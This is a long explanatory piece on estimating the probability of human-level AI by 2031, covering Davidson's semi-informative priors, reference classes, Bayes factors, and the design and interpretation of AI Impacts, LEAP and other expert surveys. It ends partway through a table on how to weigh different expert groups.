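He started from a puzzle posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you know only that the sun has risen on each of the last *N* days, how likely is it to rise tomorrow? Three sunrises are hardly enough to make anyone certain of a fourth, so the share of days on which it has risen so far, 100%, is a poor answer. Laplace assumed that the sun has some fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance is equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2). You would get the same answer by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days with a sunrise.

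After 64 years of failure to build AGI, the same method gives a 65/66 chance of failure in the next year. Multiplying the corresponding fractions for sixteen years gives an 80% chance of no AGI by 2036, and so a 20% chance of AGI by then.

Davidson thought this far too high. Under Laplace's rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. If they had counted in months instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. The rule leaves out common knowledge that ambitious research projects rarely succeed straight away. Davidson compares using it to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month.

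His remedy was to choose a more sensible chance of success in the first year, *f*, and keep the rest of Laplace's method. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(1/*f* + *n*). To find the chance of success within *m* more years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

*m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

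Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice was 1/300, which means that someone in 1956 would have thought success within 299 years as likely as not. The adviser is counting 70 years without success and forecasting the next five. With *f* at 1/300, her probability of AGI by the end of 2031 is 5/374, or about 1.3%. With *f* at 1/100, the top of Davidson's preferred range, it is about 2.9%, and at 1/1,000, the bottom, it is about 0.5% (all calculated).

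The years of failure have little to do with these low figures. With *f* at 1/300, seventy years of failure reduce the yearly chance only to 1/370. They matter far more to an optimist, whose yearly chance would fall from 1/10 to 1/80 (calculated). A sceptic who gets a very low probability from this method gets it mostly from having expected, before anyone started, that AGI would take centuries. That expectation may be sensible, but the sceptic should defend it directly instead of pointing to the decades of failure.

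A sceptic could argue for a lower figure by starting the count earlier, since people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times. If *f* is 1/100 and the count starts in 5000 BC, the chance by 2036 drops from 8.9% to 0.22%. But this calculation gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the figure rose to between 4% and 5%.

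Another objection is that AGI probably needs several separate breakthroughs. When Davidson modelled this with *f* at 1/300, his estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% for two independent breakthroughs, and to 6.9% for a hundred. It rose because he kept the chance of success within the first hundred years the same. If AGI needs many breakthroughs, success in the early decades is very unlikely, so more of that chance falls later. A sceptic could reasonably reject the fixed hundred-year chance. Someone who knew that several breakthroughs were still missing could also lower the estimate, but that would be evidence about AI itself, which this exercise leaves out.

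### Counting researchers and computing power

The calculation so far counts every year since 1956 equally, though far more people and money go into AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting effort instead of time. In one version, each 1% increase in the total years of work AI researchers have done counts as one attempt. He took normal growth for a research field to be 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, and estimated that AI research was growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, one year of AI research counts for about two and a half years in a field growing normally (calculated).

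For the adviser, 70 years of failure become about 174 failed attempts, and the five years ahead become about 12 attempts. The additional failures lower her estimate, but the additional future attempts raise it by more, because the 299 in the denominator, which comes from *f*, stays the same. Her probability of AGI by the end of 2031 rises from 1.3% to about 2.6% (calculated).

Another version defines an attempt as a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. This requires an exchange rate between computing and research, which Davidson took from an OpenAI study of image recognition. In that study, better algorithms cut the computing needed for the same performance 44-fold in seven years. This means the computing needed halved about five and a half times, in a period when the total amount of AI research roughly doubled. Davidson mostly counted one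 doubling of research as equal to five doublings of computing. On that basis, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to develop the largest system counts as about eleven ordinary years of trying (calculated).

The price of computing power fell by a factor of about 100 billion between 1956 and 2020. Suppose the largest amount used for one system has grown a thousandfold since 2020 and will grow another hundredfold by the end of 2031. With *f* still at 1/300, the chance of AGI by then works out to about 4%. But an adviser who counts computing power has already taken a view about what drives progress in AI. If further progress depends mainly on new ideas, growth in computing power raises the chance much less.

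These were Davidson's estimates in 2021 of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| What counts as an attempt | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The 15% for computing is higher than the formula alone would suggest, partly because he gave weight to starting the count only when computers became powerful enough to rival the brain, which excludes most of the past failures. The combined estimate also includes a small chance that AGI is impossible. His central estimates for later dates were 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

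The 8% estimate is out of date because five of the years it covered have passed. Davidson also calculated that it should fall to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by 2025. The original estimate must therefore have included a chance of about 3.6% that AGI would arrive between 2021 and 2025 (calculated). Spreading the updated 4.6% evenly over 2026 to 2036 gives the adviser about 2% for her five years (calculated).

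### Choosing the reference class

All these results depend heavily on *f*, which depends on the set of past cases a person compares AI with, called a *reference class*. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a plain explanation of the method, says that this choice makes a "really big difference". (It also once gives *f* as 4%, but that is the resulting chance by 2036.) Davidson used four classes and called all the arguments he drew from them fairly weak. The table shows what each class would mean for the adviser if she counts calendar years, and how strong her evidence about AI would have to be to bring her probability to 20%.

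| Reference class | *f* (Davidson) | Chance by end of 2031 (calculated) | Bayes factor needed to reach 20% (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build: lowest value | 1/3,000 | 0.2% | About 150 |
| The same: cautious estimate | 1/300 | 1.3% | About 18 |
| The same: optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 4.0% | About 6 |
| Transformative technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100 | At most 2.9% | At least 8 |
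| Past technologies that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 2.5% | At least 10 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 2.0% | About 12 |

Davidson considered the first class the most relevant, but his values for *f* within that class still differ by a factor of 60. He based them on eleven scientific and technological successes that took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out projects that never succeeded, he lowered his cautious estimate, but a sceptic might still compare AI with a failed project such as alchemy.

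The same history can also give very different priors depending on where someone starts counting. In 2016, Karnofsky cited two transitions, the agricultural and the industrial. Counting both over 10,000 years gives about a 0.1% chance of a transition in any five-year period, while counting only the industrial one over the last 300 years gives about 1.7% (both figures calculated here). Someone can therefore choose the starting point that produces the prior they want.

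In the online discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one reader suggested counting the people interested in when AI will arrive, instead of counting years. If their number grows exponentially until AI arrives, about half of all such people will live during the last doubling, so a typical person who asks the question should expect AI fairly soon. But the same reasoning would apply to any subject that is growing in popularity, whether or not anyone is close to solving it.

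Another reader, commenting on the same report, pointed out that the method should also work for other technologies in the same reference classes, such as mind reading or fully immersive virtual reality. This is a good test, because if the method predicts a revolution every few years when applied to everything researchers are working on, *f* is too high. Davidson had included his second class for this reason. He supposed that researchers were working on ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expected on average less than half of one to arrive within ten years. He based his upper limit of 1/100 on this, though he put little trust in the exact number.

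A reader commenting on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that the method was useless because AI research had no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. Nobody in 1956 made a single attempt at AGI that had a 1/300 chance of success, but the formula does not depend on the idea of attempts. Davidson shows that it also describes a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take, with long delays always remaining possible. The critic can still ask why anyone should hold those particular beliefs, and the reference classes give only limited support for them.

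Disputes over whether this is the most important century have the same problem. Ord suggested a prior that would make early people more likely to be the most influential, and MacAskill rejected it partly because the result was so sensitive to the choice of reference class. But MacAskill's own prior also depends on a reference class, since it compares people today with everyone who will ever live.

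The adviser can partly protect herself by choosing her classes before she works out what they imply, using several of them, and asking whether she would still accept each one if it had given the opposite answer. Her calendar-year estimates would then run from about 0.2% to 4%. That is a wide range, but no class in the table supports an estimate as high as 20% without evidence about AI, or one anywhere near as low as one in a million.

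### From the prior to a 20% forecast

Suppose she settles on 1.3%. She would need a Bayes factor of about 18 to reach 20%, about 32 to reach Paul's 30%, and about 4 to reach Ruth's 5%. If she starts from 2.9% instead, the factors are about 8, 14 and 2 (all calculated). By MacAskill's comparison, a factor of 18 is a little less than three independent medical trials would provide if each only just reached statistical significance. That is substantial evidence, but people find evidence that strong fairly often. In a 2022 email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*, Karnofsky said that work on these priors was mainly meant to rebut the idea of a "giant burden of proof". The figures support him for a forecast of 20% by 2031.

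The adviser should not count the same evidence twice. If she starts from the 4% based on computing power, she needs a factor of only 6 to reach 20% (calculated), but she can no longer treat the growth of computing power as new evidence. She should also be wary of multiplying factors that come from related sources. Suppose she assigns a factor of 3 each to better test results, rising revenue and changes in expert opinion. If all three reflect the release of the same few AI models, their combined factor is much less than 27.

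Her evidence might also lower her estimate. Davidson warned that his method makes near-term probabilities too high when existing AI is still far from AGI, because it ignores what that AI cannot do. He wrote this in 2021, when there were many things AI could not do nearly as well as people, such as write novels or do scientific research. How far the warning still applies depends on what AI can do now.

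The prior should also be treated as a starting point rather than as one more expert forecast. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a 2022 check of Karnofsky's dates, Simon and Vasco compared three estimates for 2036: 8% from Davidson, 18% from a model comparing AI with the brain and evolution, and 25% from a survey of AI researchers. One of their calculations gave Davidson's estimate only about 5% of the weight because it was spread over such a long period. But Davidson had deliberately left out most of what people know about AI. Experts who answer a survey have presumably already considered how long difficult research tends to take, so averaging their answers with the prior would count that consideration twice and dilute whatever else they know.

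The 20% in the earlier examples is therefore too high for someone who has looked only at history. It would be reasonable for an adviser who has already seen evidence about AI with a Bayes factor of roughly 8 to 18, but she could not count that evidence again to move from 20% to Paul's 30%.

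## Reading the expert surveys

Using history alone, the adviser estimated a probability of roughly 1% to 3% that AI will be able to do most paid work by the end of 2031. People who build and study AI know a great deal that she left out of that estimate, and researchers have been asking them to predict dates since at least 2009. None of the main surveys included her exact question, so she has to infer an answer from surveys about other events and other years.

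### The large surveys since 2012

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people, including the 100 most-cited researchers in AI and the participants in two conferences. They asked by what year there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI, using an easier definition that covers most professions. The median answers of the 170 who replied were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Their definition is close to the adviser's, but the answers are more than thirteen years old.

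AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, using its stricter definition of HLMI and its separate question about full automation of labour. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare the first three rounds:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
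| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for HLMI hardly changed, while the date for full automation moved 28 years further away. In 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, both were much closer. AI Impacts had widened its sample from two conferences to six publication venues, but researchers from the added venues gave similar answers, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the shift. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or replicating a research paper, changed much less, coming only one year closer on average for the 32 tasks in both surveys.

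AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has "sooner than we thought" in its subtitle but gives no year for HLMI or full automation. It calls this survey the largest at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. Even these answers are two years old when the adviser needs them.

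The Forecasting Research Institute tried another design in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. Participants exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts. One question was when Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. The median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100.

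### Every task or every occupation

Occupations consist of tasks, so once HLMI exists and machines can do every task, they should also be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labour should therefore be at least as likely as HLMI by any given date. Yet in 2023 respondents placed full automation about 70 years after HLMI, and the gap was more than 60 years in both earlier surveys.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but the two sets of questions differed in some ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before people estimated a date for full automation, they estimated dates for automating four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and named another that they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of obstacles.

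The preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Stewart and colleagues, suggests two more explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". They may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although they were asked to consider only feasibility. When they named occupations that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers was computing and mathematics, with 91, followed by healthcare practitioners, with 56, so some respondents may have been thinking of their own jobs.

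The choice between the two questions affects which date the public hears. AI Impacts' summary of its 2022 results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave only the HLMI date and called the omission of the other question biased. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found evidence that people have reported the HLMI results far more widely than those for full automation. A journalist who writes that researchers expect human-level AI by 2047 is using only the HLMI results, while a sceptic who writes 2116 is using only those for full automation.

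Both events are also harder to reach than the adviser's. She is asking about most paid work, which AI could do long before it could do every task or every occupation. A consistent respondent would therefore consider her event at least as likely as either of these, and perhaps much more likely.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also asked each question in two forms. It asked half the respondents how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years, and the other half how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. If people had a settled timeline in mind, the form would make little difference to their answers.

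The form of the question made a large difference. In the raw answers that Adamczewski reports, the median respondent who was given years and asked for probabilities gave a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. The median respondent who was given probabilities and asked for years halved those times, reaching 10% after 5 years and 50% after 20. Grace and colleagues do not know which form gives more accurate answers, so they give the two equal weight.

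Part of the difference may come from the answers each form of the question allows. Someone who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer 0% for every year offered, but has no natural way to say "never" if asked for the year when the chance reaches 90%. Some respondents seem to have typed enormous numbers instead. The mean answer for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, though the median was 50.

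For the adviser, these two choices of wording produce four different answers from one survey:

| Question in October 2023 | Median answer (Adamczewski) | What it implies for the end of 2031 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is HLMI within 10 years? | 10% | At most 10% |
| How many years until HLMI is 10% and 50% likely? | 5 and 20 years | About 19% |
| How likely is full automation within 10 years? | 0% | 0% |
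| How many years until full automation is 10% likely? | 40 years | Less than 10% |

The 19% figure depends on the assumption that the probability rises in a straight line between the two dates. If someone tells the adviser what "AI researchers think" about the next few years, she should ask which of these questions the researchers were answering.

### From raw answers to a published date

AI Impacts calculated the year 2047 by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaging the curves. The year does not appear in the table because it is not the median of anybody's answers.

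It used the curves because respondents had answered about different years and different probabilities. The curves were *gamma distributions*, which have only two adjustable numbers and so usually cannot match all three of a respondent's answers. Most of the fits were acceptable, but a few were badly wrong. One respondent thought there was a 90% chance of the event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Even so, the combined result hardly changed when Adamczewski used curves that matched all three answers exactly.

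The averaging matters much more. The median probability given for HLMI within ten years was 10%, but the mean was 18% because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. For full automation within ten years, the median was 0% and the mean was 6%. AI Impacts averages the probabilities for each year, so respondents who expect AI soon raise its figures for early years, while those who give very low probabilities lower its figures for distant years.

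Adamczewski took the median instead, and combined the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast. By the usual method, the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance of HLMI by 2031, the date the adviser needs. In his version, the chance that all tasks or occupations can be automated reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

He does not present this as correcting a mistake. He has "very low" confidence that the median is better than the mean here, and only moderate confidence that the two questions belong together. He is much more confident that any summary should show how far the experts disagree. For 2048, the middle half of them gave probabilities from 1% to 60%. He would also rather report two dates, such as those for 20% and 80%, than a single median year.

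If the adviser had to choose one number from the 2023 survey, the published 20% by 2031 would be hard to defend, because it depends on the question that gives earlier dates and the average that gives more weight to high answers. The 0% from the full-automation question would be no easier to defend, because it concerns a much harder event than hers and comes from a form of question that tends to produce later dates.

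### Who replied, and who did not

Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part in its survey. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who are not very worried about AI may not have opened the survey, and would probably have answered differently. Sarma and colleagues mention the related risk that surveys overrepresent people who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

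AI Impacts compared how often different groups of researchers replied and found that most groups did so at similar rates, which makes it less likely that one kind of researcher dominated the sample. But two researchers with the same job, country and seniority can have very different views about the future of AI, and comparing groups would not reveal whether the one who finds the subject exciting was more likely to reply.

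The 85% of researchers missing from the survey could change the average substantially. Respondents who answered about HLMI within ten years gave it an 18% chance on average. If the missing researchers would have said 5%, the average for all researchers would be about 7%. If they would have said 25%, it would be about 24%. The adviser cannot tell from the survey which average is closer to the truth, so she can have only limited confidence in any precise figure.

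Changes between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves. If enthusiasts were more likely to reply in both 2022 and 2023, comparing the two surveys would largely cancel out the resulting bias. It would not cancel out if ChatGPT had changed which researchers wanted to take part.

In October 2025 AI Impacts also answered critics of its questions about human extinction. According to its *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey considered such outcomes in two different ways. In 2023, four precise wordings produced similar results, with a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is a good reply, because a result that holds across several wordings is less likely to come from any one of them. But the same test counts against the forecast dates, because their median moved by decades when AI Impacts varied the questions.

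Survey results also depend on who is invited. Respondents who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Respondents' employers may also affect the results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI could speed up its own development explosively. The sample was too small and selective to show how common each view is, but a survey with more company researchers might well give earlier dates.

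### What the LEAP panel forecast in 2026

The most useful recent survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Every month the institute surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Because it can return to the same people, a change in their answers is more likely to mean they have changed their minds.

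Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included questions about AGI. To qualify, an AI system had to be on sale and cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It also had to do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation better than a professional who outperformed 90% of their colleagues in 2025.

The institute then asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that such a system existed. It also asked when this would happen, if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would happen. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

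The results appeared in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), under a heading that gave "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Someone who reads only the heading will think the experts consider AGI by 2050 as likely as not. But 2050 is the median only if the panel does come to agree before 2100, and the experts left a 20% chance that it won't. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall figures:

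| By the end of | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Rough overall chance (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057 or 2058, if it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065 (calculated).

The overall figures are rough because each one combines the medians from two separate questions, and the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Imagine a panel of three. Anna gives AGI a 100% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Ben answers 80% and 40%, and Carla answers 50% and 10%. The medians are 80% and 25%, as in LEAP, and multiplying them gives a 20% chance by 2039. But the three experts' own overall chances are 25%, 32% and 5%, so the median is 25%. If Anna had answered 100% and 10%, and Carla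 60% and 25%, the separate medians would be the same, but the median overall chance would be 15%. The adviser can say "about 20% by 2039", but only the individual answers would show whether that matches the experts' median overall chance.

She also has to turn a forecast for 2039 into one for 2031. If the 20% were spread evenly from the time of the survey to the end of 2039, about 8% would fall before the end of 2031 (calculated). The true figure could be a few points higher or lower, because the published results do not show whether the experts thought the early or the late part of that period more likely. Compared with her prior of 1.3%, 8% would correspond to a Bayes factor of about 7 (calculated).

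The event also differs from hers in ways that push the probability in both directions. LEAP's definition is easier to meet than Paul's in one respect, because it leaves out physical work, while his includes nursing and bricklaying. But LEAP's requires AI to beat very good professionals in every non-physical occupation, and Paul's requires it only to match the people who now do most of the work.

The question is also about agreement among the panellists. They might take years to accept that a system qualifies, especially if it does badly in one or two obscure occupations. They might also agree too early, if a very impressive system persuades most of them before anyone has checked every occupation. By 2050 the panel may have different members, who may not share the present members' standards. The 2022 tournament had a similar problem, since it depended on when one philosopher would be convinced.

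The definition of AGI in the institute's article is harder to report correctly because a footnote states it differently. The footnote describes AGI as a commercial system that exceeds the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and it does not mention cost. The full definition requires the system to beat only the 90th percentile, and it is the better one to use when quoting the result.

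### When a share of people turns into a probability

A reporting error about LEAP's first wave, from the summer of 2025, still circulates. The institute described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one of "rapid" progress that resembled some predictions by AI company leaders. It asked the panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each scenario most closely matched the real world. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

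The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would come closest to reality. After criticism from readers, including a blogger who writes as titotal, it corrected both its report and the launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. But the original wording had already spread, and in December 2025 the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated the result as a 23% chance.

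The two statements can be far apart. Suppose *p* is the probability an expert gives to rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects a share *a* of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she expects a share *b* to say so anyway, because people judge the same world differently. The share she should forecast is then

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*.

Suppose an expert expects 80% of the panel to recognise rapid progress if it happens and 10% to see it if it doesn't. If she forecasts that 23% of the panel will report rapid progress, this implies that she gives it a probability of about 19%. If she instead expects shares of 60% and 20%, the same forecast implies a probability of about 8%, and with 60% and 5% it implies about 33%. Experts could therefore forecast 23% whether they think rapid progress is very unlikely or fairly likely. A reader who knows only that the original report was wrong can't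 tell whether to revise the figure up or down.

The Wave 8 question about AGI does not have this fault, because the institute asked how likely it was that a majority would agree. So the 80% is a real probability, even though the event is a change in the panel's opinion.

People make a similar mistake with a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That figure is the share of respondents who held this opinion, and it doesn't mean that AGI has a 24% chance of arriving, though sceptics often cite it as evidence that AGI is far away.

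The AAAI question also concerned a method and gave no date. A researcher could agree that bigger versions of current systems will not be enough and still expect somebody to find the missing idea by 2029. Another could think that scaling will work but take until 2060. The term "current approaches" is also unclear, since companies change their methods while they add computing power. The result does count a little against early arrival, because researchers who doubt that scaling is enough see one fewer route to AGI, but the adviser still needs another source for a date.

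### Answers that go out of date

Wave 8 was about seven months old when the adviser began her work, and some of its forecasts had quickly become outdated. The panel forecast METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete, this time at an 80% success rate. When the wave opened, the best model could do tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the wave closed, METR published a result of just over three hours. The median expert also expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

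The panel's opinions on a broader question had moved more slowly. In the summer of 2025, and again in Wave 8, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among those who answered both times, the average level experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average for superforecasters rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

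In Wave 8, the experts gave an average probability of 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, the highest level, which the institute compares to the rise of humans. Adding these gives a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, well above the rough 20% for AGI by 2039. The difference may arise partly because the 35% comes from averages, which a few very high answers can raise, while the 20% comes from medians. Some experts may also think AI could transform society without beating professionals in every non-physical occupation.

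Users of prediction sites can revise their forecasts at any time, which is the sites' main advantage over surveys. In early 2026, the Metaculus median was about 2033, much earlier than LEAP's 2050. Part of the gap comes from Metaculus's definition of AGI, which is easier to meet. Metaculus users also choose whether to take part, so their median does not represent any profession. Even the Metaculus median predates the events of the autumn.

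In November, METR's estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research led many people to reconsider their dates, as Mowshowitz (2026) describes in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Lifland and colleagues now all think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. A change of mind among a few specialists does not show what a large panel would now say, but it gives the adviser a reason to look for a newer LEAP wave before she relies on the last one. Another reason is that AI experts have mostly underestimated progress over the past 18 months, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

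### What the experts agree on

The experts do not agree on a date. The medians of 2047, 2050, 2073 and 2116 come from different questions and calculations, and the answers behind each one vary widely. When AI Impacts asked how likely HLMI was within ten years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 0% to 50%. Even for one ordinary job, retail salesperson, the middle half of answers ranged from a 30% to a 90% chance that machines could do it by 2043.

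The experts also do not agree on a range. LEAP's years from 2039 to 2065 describe how uncertain the median expert is, not how far the experts differ from one another. They should not be read as the period in which half the experts place AGI. In the AI Impacts data, Adamczewski found that the probabilities experts gave for full automation by 2080 and by 2100 fell into two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. A probability of 50% would represent few people in either cluster.

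Researchers may not realise how much they disagree. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some of them how much their view of when HLMI would arrive differed from the typical AI researcher's. Grace and colleagues report that 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Experts also disagreed sharply about narrower achievements. In a 2025 LEAP forecast, the most optimistic quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave 30%.

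There is more agreement that AI could eventually match people than about when it might. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will recognise AGI this century. The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed agreed that AI might one day improve itself repeatedly, but disagreed about when.

The closest experts come to agreement about the near term is in not ruling out human-level AI, and some do rule it out. At least 15% of those who answered the fixed-year question about HLMI gave it no chance within ten years, and at least half did so for full automation. But the median answer on HLMI was 10%, and LEAP's results suggest about 8% by the end of 2031. The adviser can truthfully tell the government that typical surveyed experts think human-level AI by then is unlikely but possible. She cannot say that they agree on 8% or have rejected Paul's 30%, because nobody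 has asked them about the event he described.

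## Judging which experts to trust: knowledge, interests and past accuracy

The adviser's answer will depend a good deal on which experts she listens to. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which reports LEAP's early results, attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. She doesn't know enough about AI to tell directly which experts are right.

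The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between people who claim to be experts and contradict each other:

- the arguments they give, and how well they answer one another
- whether other experts agree with them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past record

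The adviser hears from AI researchers, company leaders, superforecasters, economists and a few specialists who spend most of their time forecasting AI. She learns something different about them from each kind of evidence.

### How experts answer each other

Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if only an expert can tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if an outsider can check it. The adviser can look up what an AI company earned last year, but she can't judge whether its training methods will keep working. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so she can seldom follow the whole argument.

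The adviser can still watch how the experts respond to each other's arguments. If Ruth has an answer to every point Paul makes and Paul never manages to answer hers, Goldman thinks the adviser has some reason to believe that Ruth knows more, even if the adviser can't assess the answers. Quick and fluent replies are much weaker evidence, because people can learn to debate well without learning anything about the subject.

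In the 1960s, judging AI experts by how they responded to critics would have worked better than judging them by reputation. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the time in a report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, thinks Dreyfus was largely right, and for roughly the right reasons. The researchers he criticised hardly responded, and when they did, they often misrepresented him in ways that anyone could detect by reading his report. A careful outsider would therefore have had grounds to trust Dreyfus over some of the world's most respected computer scientists. Muehlhauser admits that he might have failed to do so himself, perhaps by never reading the report or by assuming that the experts had good reasons for ignoring it.

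### When agreement adds weight

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, but someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by hearing a hundred followers. Once one expert has made a claim, the Bayes factor for a second expert's agreement is

P(second agrees, if the first is right) / P(second agrees, if the first is wrong).

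Suppose a forecaster tells the adviser that human-level AI will arrive by 2031, and this doubles her odds, taking her from 20% to 33%. Then a second forecaster agrees. If he repeats the first one's opinions 80% of the time, right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 33%. If he works things out for himself, and agrees 80% of the time when the first forecaster is right but only 40% of the time when she is wrong, the ratio is 2 and the adviser should move to 50%. (The starting figure and the rates of agreement are assumed, and the results are calculated.)

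In their November 2026 update, Lifland and five colleagues all brought their dates forward, and they name METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic as the biggest single influence. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is close to 1.3, all six forecasts will probably be too early. The adviser should count them as more than one opinion, since each forecaster also has other reasons, but as far fewer than six.

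Large surveys have the same problem in a milder form, since many researchers use the same products and read the same papers. Goldman concludes that a smaller group can deserve more trust than a larger one if its members are more reliable and think more independently. He would not tell a layperson to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

### A question without a field of its own

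No degree or job certifies anyone to forecast human-level AI, so readers cannot check a forecaster's qualifications as a patient can check a surgeon's. Karnofsky made this point in 2021, when he listed the questions behind his own forecast. They included how AI models compare with animal brains (neuroscience), how fast economies can grow (economics) and how past AI hype turned out (history). He compared forecasting AI to predicting an election, which is different from studying how governments and voters interact.

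He particularly objected to relying on AI researchers alone. He thought this was like asking companies that develop solar panels or drill for oil to forecast climate change. They know part of the answer, but building a technology is different from forecasting its effects. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, adds that a person can publish AI papers by specialising in one type of algorithm without being good at judging trends across the field. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues from psychological studies that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as novices.

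For the adviser's question, the five groups know roughly these things:

| Group | Knows most about | Usually depends on others for |
|---|---|---|
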